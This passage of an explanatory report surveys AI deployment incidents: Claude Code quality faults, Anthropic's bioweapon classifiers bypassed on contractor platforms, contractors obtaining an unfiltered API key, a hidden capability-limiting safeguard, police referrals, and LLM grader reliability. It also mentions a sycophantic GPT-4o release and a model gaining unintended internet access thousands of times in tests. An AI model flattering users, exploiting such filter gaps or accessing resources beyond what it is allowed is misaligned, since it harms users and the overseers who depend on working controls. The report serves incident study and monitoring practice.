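A 3% increase could easily come from a busy Monday or a new group of users, while a 64% increase would stand out. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine change in traffic.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Once that happened, their next messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience while others noticed nothing. Because the faults also differed across models and hardware, the complaints contradicted one another and pointed to no single cause.

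Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and deploys the change to a small group. The tests missed the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final result can therefore give a perfect score to a run that included a mistake. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing has changed.

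Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the faulty exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. Besides adding to vote counts, a thumbs-down can therefore give engineers a conversation they are allowed to read. Faults that mostly affect users who don't give feedback will remain harder to trace.

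Anthropic rolled back the incorrect setting on 2 September and began correcting the misrouting on 4 September. It removed the faulty token selection code from one model on 4 September and, after noticing further complaints, from another on 12 September. It also removed the code from Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the problem there, and switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

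For the future, it added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read, write and run code on a programmer's computer. In March and April 2026, many programmers reported that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes these problems to three changes to the product. The API that other developers use to access the same models was unaffected.

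On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change.

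The tests had revealed the loss of quality, so this was a misjudgement about what users wanted. Users first complained about the delay, which they could see at once, and complained about quality only after they had worked with the faster version.

A caching bug followed on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session quicker and cheaper to resume, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. As Claude continued with less and less of this record, it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have reused.

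The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that started a new session and finished in ten minutes could not trigger it. Two unrelated changes also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the customers' version. The company took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

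On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

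A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the model normally solves 70% of test tasks and the instruction lowers this to 67%, detecting the drop would take about 3,760 tasks per version, by the formula for A/B tests. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a few hundred could still be too few.

Complaints had reached the press before Anthropic published its explanation. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 14 April that users suspected the company of saving computing power. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, denied that the company had deliberately weakened the model. He said that Anthropic had lowered the effort setting because users thought Claude consumed too many tokens.

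Some of the best outside evidence came from the records of one user, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD. She analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had gone from reading several files before an edit to editing almost immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Cherny replied that Anthropic had only stopped displaying the full reasoning. That change could explain why the recorded reasoning looked shorter, but not why Claude read fewer files.

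InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes. The dates match less well, because in Nolan's account the shift Laurenzo measured ran from late February into early March, and Anthropic did not lower the effort setting until 4 March. An earlier change, such as a feature introduced in February that lets the model determine how much it thinks, may have contributed. Laurenzo's sessions may also not be typical of other programmers' work.

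InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced it had removed them. The user reported better results from a workaround, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround targeted five problems at once, and the user made no controlled comparison, so the improvement can't be attributed to fixing any one of them.

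### How long the faults lasted

| Fault | In use | Result of earlier checks | What led to its discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24–29 April 2025, about 5 days | Good test and A/B results; some testers uneasy | Early use and user feedback |
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August 2025; fixed in stages from 4 September, after 30 days | Not detected | User complaints |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025, 8 days | Not detected | Investigation after complaints |
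| Faulty token selection | Late August to 4–12 September 2025, 9 to 18 days | Not detected | Investigation and further complaints |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026, 34 days | Small loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted | User complaints |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026, 15 days | Passed code reviews, software tests and staff use | User complaints |
| Brevity instruction | 16–20 April 2026, 4 days | No decline in weeks of tests | Wider tests during the investigation |

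These periods include the time needed to notice a fault, find its cause and repair it, in proportions that differ between incidents. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem three days after the release began and could restore the old version without knowing exactly which change had caused the problem. Anthropic needed about three weeks to open an investigation into the 2025 complaints. With the lower effort setting, Anthropic knew from the start what it had changed, and it spent most of the 34 days making the setting easier to find and deciding whether to reverse it.

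How quickly a decline is noticed seems to depend more on the share of users affected than on how bad each answer is. Thai words in an English answer are more conspicuous than flattery, but few people received them. The brevity instruction lasted only four days because Anthropic was already investigating and had begun to test each line of the prompt. Without that work, the 3% decline might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

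In each episode, several changes overlapped, and ordinary users saw effects that the company had missed or undervalued in its measurements. Overlapping changes make faults harder to trace because reversing one may bring only a partial recovery. A programmer whose sessions improved on 7 April, when the effort setting went back up, could still have run into the caching bug until 10 April. The company introduced the brevity instruction and a new model, Opus 4.7, on 16 April, so anyone who switched models that day had two possible explanations for any decline.

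### Which remedies have worked

Reversing the change is the best-supported remedy. OpenAI used it to withdraw the sycophantic model within days, before fully understanding the cause. Reversal works only if a company keeps the old version available and knows which release to undo, which was the difficulty in August 2025.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a launch rule about behaviour can work, at least when tests detect the problem. The post-mortems give no results for OpenAI's early trials with volunteers.

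Anthropic's 2025 remedies have a mixed record. In spring 2026 the company could immediately rule out a fault in the systems that run its models. The more sensitive evaluations and continuous live tests should have made this possible, but their role is unclear because Anthropic does not say how it ruled the fault out. It again found early complaints hard to separate from normal variation, and its tests again failed at first to reproduce the reported problems. The 2025 remedies had concentrated on how the models ran, but the 2026 faults were in the product built around them.

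Anthropic now plans to run broad tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, because testing a prompt line by line found a real problem. It also had its automated code reviewer recheck the code that had introduced the caching bug. With Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it was a single bug that the staff already knew about. A useful trial would also count how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

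Other promises, such as having more staff use the exact version customers have, address known causes but have no published results yet. Gradual release would help with a fault like the caching bug only if each stage lasted long enough for people to leave a session and come back. Gradual release also exposes fewer users at first, which limits the harm but produces fewer complaints. Anthropic's small test groups in 2025 had the same limitation.

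### The limits of accounts written by companies

Companies choose which failures to write about. All three episodes involved public complaints, and in each the company eventually found a cause it could explain. A company would be less likely to publish a post-mortem of a decline that users never noticed or that engineers never explained. The detection times in the table therefore can't serve as industry averages, and the true average could well be longer.

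A company also has an interest in how a decline in quality is explained. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, and its technical account is detailed and plausible, but outsiders cannot inspect its servers. Some readers quoted by InfoQ suspected that the reasoning was deleted to save money rather than time. The post-mortem mentions both shorter waits and lower costs for users, and the published evidence cannot settle which motive mattered most.

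Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The testers' unease about the GPT-4o update seemed important after the update failed, but OpenAI has not reported how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. As a hypothetical example, suppose testers have doubts about 20 of 100 updates, and five of the 100 are harmful. Even if the 20 include all five, blocking every doubtful update would stop 15 good updates along with the five harmful ones. That could still be worthwhile if holding an update for another week of tests would do the company little harm.

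The same gap affects any conclusion about which checks failed. The post-mortems cover only releases that passed the checks and then went wrong. They leave out the releases that passed and went well, and the bad ones that the checks stopped. To estimate how much a check helps, a company would have to record the check's result for every release, including cancelled ones, and whether users later had problems.

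## Incidents in moderation and escalation

Even an accurate moderation classifier can't prevent harm if traffic bypasses it or nobody acts on its flags. Several incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 began with one of these two failures.

### Traffic that bypassed the filters

AI companies pay contractors to chat with their models, rate the answers and try to provoke bad ones. Anthropic's contractors do this work on its human feedback platforms. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.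 Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a single flag, meant for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging. Normally each backs up the other, since a log would show harmful requests getting through if a filter stopped blocking them. Without the log, the platforms produced no alarms, just as if every contractor had behaved well.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped someone who wanted help with a known type of weapon. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at a vendor as a red-teamer, someone paid to attack a model's safeguards.

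To find out what had happened, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Who produced the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teamers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other users | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

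Reading all 62 remaining transcripts gives good evidence about them. The evidence on the red-teamers is weaker, because even if 30 of their 378 transcripts show nothing bad, the full set could still contain about 35 bad ones. An attacker would also be hardest to recognise in this group, because red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job.

The conversations that Sonnet 5 did not flag are a larger source of uncertainty, and random checks could hardly reduce it. If one exchange in ten million were dangerous, the collection would contain about 13. By the rule of three, a team would have to read 30 million exchanges without finding a dangerous one to rule out that rate. It would be more practical to hide known dangerous transcripts among the others and count how many the model flags.

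Anthropic also corrected the rating in its February report for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk very low without considering the feedback platforms, and now says the risk at that time was low. In its August report, the company also raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from very low to low, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

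The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outsider's tip after this access had been possible for several weeks.

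Anthropic says the discovery of the 11-month gap makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, shares this concern. He expects that many people who get past a classifier have found a way around it, without needing a cleverly worded prompt. He also points to an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed this only in a later large-scale review.

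A smaller company can make the same mistake. Suppose Brackwell gives its testers a login that skips the threat classifier, and 6% of all conversations use it. If threats are equally common with either login, the classifier's recall falls from 90% to 84.6% (0.94 × 0.90), and anyone who knows about the testers' login can avoid the classifier. Brackwell could catch this by comparing the number of conversations answered each day with the number scored. It could also send a test message through every route, including staff-only routes, and check that the classifier flags it.

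### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with hidden steering that weakened some answers about building advanced language models. Flagged biology requests went to a weaker model, and users could see the switch.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original description of the safeguard. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's activations as it worked, or apply a small amount of extra training. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The targets included the design of AI chips and the systems that train one model on many machines. In the launch announcement, Anthropic listed its other filters and promised to tell users whenever those intervened, but it left this one out. The description appeared only in the system card, a 319-page safety document.

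Anthropic had reasons for both the restriction and hiding it. In its *System Card* (2026), the company worries about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack similar safeguards, though it is unsure how serious this is. Its terms already prohibit using Claude to build competing models, and a classifier also restrains people who ignore them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that, for national security reasons, Anthropic also did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

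Anthropic gave a more technical reason for secrecy. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. Automated attacks often try many versions of a prompt and build on those that get past the filter. Attackers can see from a refusal message which attempts failed, but a slightly worse answer is much harder to interpret. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises the objection that if hiding a safeguard makes it stronger, Anthropic should have wanted to hide the ones for biology and cybersecurity as well.

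Critics objected to both parts of the policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model to advance the frontier while holding others back. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in "an under the table fashion". Much of safety researchers' work resembles the development of new models, and they could not tell whether the filter applied to them.

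The objection most relevant to monitoring is that users can't report false alarms they don't know about. When they see a refusal, they can report it as a mistake, and the company can use the report to correct its classifier. The restriction could also spread to more subjects without anyone outside the company noticing, because users would see only a general decline in quality, as they did with the faults in Claude Code.

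In its apology on 10 June, Anthropic called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June, the revised system card described a safeguard that visibly switches to the older Opus 4.8. The restriction remained, but developers who use the API now receive a reason with each refusal. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, treats Anthropic's aim as legitimate and the secrecy as the serious mistake.

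Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change while it refined the classifiers, but the published accounts give no false-positive rate from before or after. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* said that Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The commenter thought the work was good and would not have noticed the switch without the message.

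More false alarms can still leave users better off if each one does less damage. A researcher who sees the switch to Opus 4.8 can rephrase the question or use another company's model. If the restriction is hidden, the researcher might spend days on a weak design and blame the idea. A deployer can also see the switch in the trace.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In the next two cases, a classifier did process the conversations, and the dispute is about what the company did afterwards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco that August.

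Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It says the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family says OpenAI never ended a conversation, alerted his parents or brought in a person. The complaint also alleges that the last image he sent scored zero for self-harm risk, so the system may have missed one of the most important signs.

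OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer, filed in November 2025. It attributed the death to misuse of ChatGPT and cited its terms, which prohibit use by minors without a parent's consent and any use for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. The complaint and the answer contain the opposing parties' claims, not court findings.

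The two sides' numbers can both be correct. ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times while the moderation system flagged 377 messages and no person looked at any of them. The dispute therefore depends largely on what a company should do when its automated advice has not worked.

If the complaint's figures are right, the pattern across the account was much clearer than any single score. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 200 harmless messages a teenager sent each week, it would produce about two false flags a week, and if the errors were independent, a week with 20 would almost never occur. But real errors cluster. For example, a student writing a play about suicide could trigger the classifier all week. A sudden rise in flags is therefore a good reason for a trained person to review the account, but it does not prove that someone is in danger.

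On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a general statement that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content. It also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later it introduced parental controls, under which a small team can review signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account and alert the parents. These alerts provide a step between a helpline message and a call to the police, but only for families that have linked their accounts.

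### The account linked to Tumbler Ridge

In the Canadian case, people did read the flagged conversations. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The attacker also died. Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had known about the attacker's ChatGPT account since June 2025.

Automated checks had flagged conversations about gun violence, and staff had reviewed them. According to the newspaper, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting. Its threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent plan to cause serious physical harm, and it had not seen one.

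Closing the account was a weak safeguard, since OpenAI later found that the attacker had opened a second one. A ban can also make it harder for the company to follow what the person does next.

In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, OpenAI described new rules for referrals. Specialists in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. The criteria also became more flexible, because a person may pose an imminent risk without naming a target, a method and a time in the chat. OpenAI said it would have referred the account under these rules. It promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

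This shows that OpenAI came to regard its old threshold as too high. It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the attack, because about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. The police had already visited the home over mental health concerns, and had at one point taken guns away and later returned them. They might have considered the chats important new information, or they might have made another visit with the same result.

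### Anthropic's calls to the police

A few months later, reports of police referrals by Anthropic raised the opposite worry. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) compares two cases using press accounts of police records.

In August 2026 a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told officers that the man intended to kill its employees, according to a police report obtained by *The San Francisco Standard*. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

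About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to accounts of her arrest report in *Gizmodo* and The Next Web, an automated check flagged the messages, people at Anthropic read them and the company informed the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faced a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

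These accounts establish that Anthropic made the referrals and that the police acted on at least one, but not that either person planned an attack. An arrest report gives the officers' grounds for suspicion, and a charge is an allegation. The users' explanations are also untested, and someone with a real plan might call it a joke too.

In the San Francisco case, the man wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, more than three and a half days later. That was slow if the danger was imminent. Extra time can help reviewers avoid a mistake, but the public account does not explain how Anthropic used it. A company spokesperson said the safeguards process had worked as intended.

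Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly and by what standard, or what happens to conversations that fall just short of the threshold. Users who do not know the threshold cannot judge whether it is reasonable or whether the company applies it consistently. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent.

### How certain a company should be before it calls the police

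The first argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack can kill many people, while a wrong referral can be frightening and costly. A company also sees only what someone types, while the police may know about earlier threats or access to weapons, so a chat that looks ambiguous to OpenAI could be decisive for them. Threats can be real even when they sound exaggerated. Brinsa cites reports that, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

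Supporters of a higher threshold point to the number of innocent people involved. Suppose that a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence, and compare two invented rules:

| Rule for a referral | Real plans referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user names a target, a method and a time | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Specialists see a possible imminent risk | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

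The flexible rule catches 30 more people with real plans, but it also sends the police to 950 more people with no plan, or about 32 for each additional plan caught. Many of those 950 would be joking, writing fiction or venting anger. Some would be in a mental health crisis, which armed officers can make worse. A mistaken visit can also cause lasting harm because of a person's immigration status or past dealings with the police.

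Even so, 32 mistaken visits might be acceptable for a good chance of stopping a mass shooting. That depends on how often referrals prevent violence and how often visits cause harm, and the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic are too few to estimate either. It also depends on who responds. If the suspicion is wrong, a call from a trained crisis worker does less harm than an arrest, so a company could justify the call on weaker evidence.

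A lower threshold for police referrals could also make some users afraid to confide in a chatbot, as human review could. The company would then miss their warnings, so its recall could fall even as it refers more of the cases it sees. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. It would probably be smaller if the company explained in advance which statements lead to a referral, but a person planning an attack could use that explanation to avoid detection.

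Companies can keep the threshold for human review well below the threshold for calling the police. A low review threshold would have helped in the case the Raine family describes, where the alleged failure was that no person ever looked at the conversations. It would not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and still disagreed about whether to call the police.

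## What teams report about review, automated grading and release checks

An assistant in a deployed application is more likely to quote an outdated price or fail to transfer a customer to a person when it should than to cause a lawsuit or a call to the police. Teams find these common failures by reading traces, then try to prevent them in the next version.

### From traces to written criteria

In an invented example, two Brackwell employees read 200 traces, half chosen at random and half from conversations that led to a complaint. They note what went wrong in each bad answer and group the notes. Most fall into four groups: the assistant relied on an outdated page, described the wrong product, promised something that Brackwell's policy does not allow, or failed to hand over to a person. If the notes were all in a single group labelled "unhelpful", nobody would know what to repair.

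In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models. Some teams had plenty of test results but could not turn them into improvements. They could not tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure. One interviewee avoids this problem by listing the outcomes that must not happen, deriving requirements from them and linking every test to a requirement, so that a failed test points to what broke.

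The next step is to turn each group into a yes-or-no question for a reviewer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends replacing a vague goal such as "accurate" with specific checks, such as whether dates and numbers match the source. Ordinary code can do some of these checks, but Brackwell needs a person or a language model for others, such as "Does the answer promise a refund or return that current policy does not support?"

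People often change their criteria once they start to apply them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports this from an early test of a tool that helps developers write criteria and graders. Nine practitioners recruited through Twitter judged how well a model picked out well-known names in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first rejected any list containing an entry that was not a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most entries were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said.

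Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Their study covered only nine experienced developers in sessions of about an hour, which is too little to establish how common the drift is, and the models it used are long out of date. But the drift came from people learning what they wanted, so better models would not necessarily remove it.

It also affects any chart of quality over time. If Brackwell decides in March that "you can probably return it" counts as a promise, the measured failure rate will rise even though the answers are the same. Reviewers can keep the figures comparable by relabelling a sample of earlier answers under the new wording.

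### Checking a grader against human labels

Brackwell now gives the question about promises to an automated grader. Before relying on it, staff label 400 random answers that played no part in writing the grader's instructions:

| | Staff: unsupported promise | Staff: no unsupported promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: flagged** | 14 | 10 |
| **Grader: passed** | 6 | 370 |

The grader and the staff agree on 384 of 400 answers (96%), but a grader that passed every answer would agree on 95%. The grader found 14 of the 20 unsupported promises (70% recall), and 14 of its 24 flags were right (58%). With only 20 real cases, the true recall could be from about 46% to 88%.

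Staff then read the 16 disagreements. In four of the six missed cases, the grader had compared the answer with pages found by the assistant's search, one of which was out of date. It would have passed the answer about the six-week-old kettle for the same reason. Brackwell therefore gives the grader the current policy as well. In three of the ten apparent false alarms, the grader was right and the staff had overlooked a promise, so they correct those labels. They need fresh labels to test the revised grader because they adjusted it to fit the existing ones.

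A grader may also guess when it lacks the evidence to decide. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting it answer "Unknown", and Brackwell could pass those cases to a person.

### How well graders agree with people

An application much like Brackwell's shows how an average score can mislead. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2:

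| | Human average | Grader average | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the documents found | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| Correct | 1.24 | 1.44 | 0.14 |

On the first measure, the averages are almost identical because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low, but agreement on individual answers is only moderate. A team might use such a grader to track the average, provided the grader's errors stay the same, but could not rely on it to find the customers who received a wrong answer.

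Graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. Based on the published counts, the grader rejected about 97% of the answers that people rejected, but people had accepted 28% of the answers it rejected. Some of those were correct but lacked detail. The calculated kappa is about 0.74, much higher than for the student assistant. The human raters' labels were more reliable because they had an official answer to each question, which live questions seldom have.

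In the largest recent test, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), 21 models made about 541,000 judgements, choosing the better of two answers on three public benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the best graders agreed with human experts about 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.5. The paper attributes the gap to chance, but chance explains only part of it, since 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that the experts judged to be a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so the graders may have particular trouble when two answers are about equally good.

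The graders' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether the grader can recognise a correct answer. Brackwell therefore can't choose a grader from a public ranking alone.

A grader that gives the same verdict each time it repeats a comparison may still be wrong. When Norman and colleagues reran the same comparisons with Qwen 3, a small model, it almost always repeated its choice. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared in both positions. A team comparing an old and a new version can run each comparison in both orders and count a preference only when the same version wins both times.

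Agreement between automated graders can't replace human labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* calls the bias toward longer answers a persistent problem, but Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of the 21 models they tested. Their result is direct evidence about recent models, though it covers only one set of instructions and only English text.

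Graders' tendency to favour their own output has proved harder to remove. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. Combining several graders reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

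The size of the bias varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders also tended to favour other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. If Brackwell moves its assistant to a model from the grader's family, scores could rise without any improvement in the assistant. A grader from another family avoids that problem, but it still has to be at least as accurate as the one it replaces.

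Teams should also validate a grader on the kind of text it will judge. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed a formal test of whether it could replace a human reviewer when grading solutions written by people, but failed it when grading solutions written by language models. The comparison involved few reviewers, so it gives only a rough indication. Still, a grader for a chatbot reads only model-written answers, so good results on students' essays would be weak evidence that it works.

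### Regression sets, staged release and a way back

The failures that staff and graders confirm go into the regression set. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run at every change, and shows why even sensible-looking changes need testing. Adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut one small model's passes from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30 in tests of whether it cited and followed its documents. Thirty cases per task are enough to detect a drop that large, but not one of a few percentage points. Stricter instructions about the output format improved data extraction in both models tested.

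One run of each case may not be enough, because the same question can produce different answers. If the assistant gets a case wrong one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, while five runs have about a 67% chance. The expected answers also need to be kept up to date. After Brackwell shortened its return period, any old case that expected "60 days" would have failed the correct answer.

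A new version that passes can go to a small share of customers. Suppose 5% of Brackwell's conversations, or 500 a day, use the new version, and 5% of answers normally contain an unsupported promise. If the new version doubles that rate to 10%, accurate human labels on about 430 answers from each version would probably reveal the increase, according to the formula for A/B tests. The grader in the table misses some promises and flags some good answers, so it would measure the change as a rise from 6.0% to 9.4%. It would need about 980 answers from each version, or two days of the new version's traffic. A rise from 5% to 6% would take 16 days to detect even with perfect labels. A small release therefore protects most customers from a large fault, but a subtle fault will usually go undetected.

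Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* and found that teams released agents to employees first because mistakes did less damage internally and experts were nearby. But employees may not ask the same questions as customers, so an internal release cannot replace a limited public one.

Brackwell should be able to roll back the model, the system prompt and the document index separately, because restoring the complete September version would also bring back the old returns page. At least one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed keeps older models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent's workflow.

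Restoring the software does not undo promises already made, so staff still have to search the traces to find affected customers. People may also have lost the ability to work without the tool. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn of this in health care and recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

### What practitioners say they do

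Pan and colleagues also ran a survey from July to October 2025. They advertised it at a summit and a meetup on AI agents, in an online course and through professional networks, and received 306 responses. Of these, 86 concerned agents in full or trial use, and only 31 answered the question about evaluation:

| Method | Share of the 31 |
|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% |
| An automated grader | 52% |
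| Fixed rules | 42% |

Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share for human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The category is also broad, including both users who approve an agent's suggestion before it takes effect and experts who review answers during development.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. All the teams with an automated grader also used human review. In some teams, experts reviewed cases graded with low confidence and a random sample of those graded with high confidence.

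Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025, recruiting them through professional networks, social media and conferences. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 consulted experts and 12 relied on informal first impressions, but only three used a language model as a grader. One interviewee had rejected the idea because nobody could trace how the grader reached its verdict. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort.

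The studies differ on how common automated graders are, which is unsurprising given their small samples and different kinds of product. In all of them, people did most of the checking. The two newer studies collected their data in 2025, and the use of graders may well have grown since then.

Rao and colleagues' workshops suggest why so much remains manual. Participants described a shortage of reliable labels to compare outputs with, and asked how large a change should trigger a review. Some said it was unclear what to do after monitoring found an anomaly. Others worried about the cost of keeping people involved and about finding qualified staff. These comments do not show how many organisations face each obstacle.

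None of this evidence shows that monitored applications do less harm. The researchers recorded what people said about their work and did not compare those accounts with traces or incidents. Pan and colleagues focused on agents that had reached at least trial use, so their main findings don't cover projects that failed earlier.

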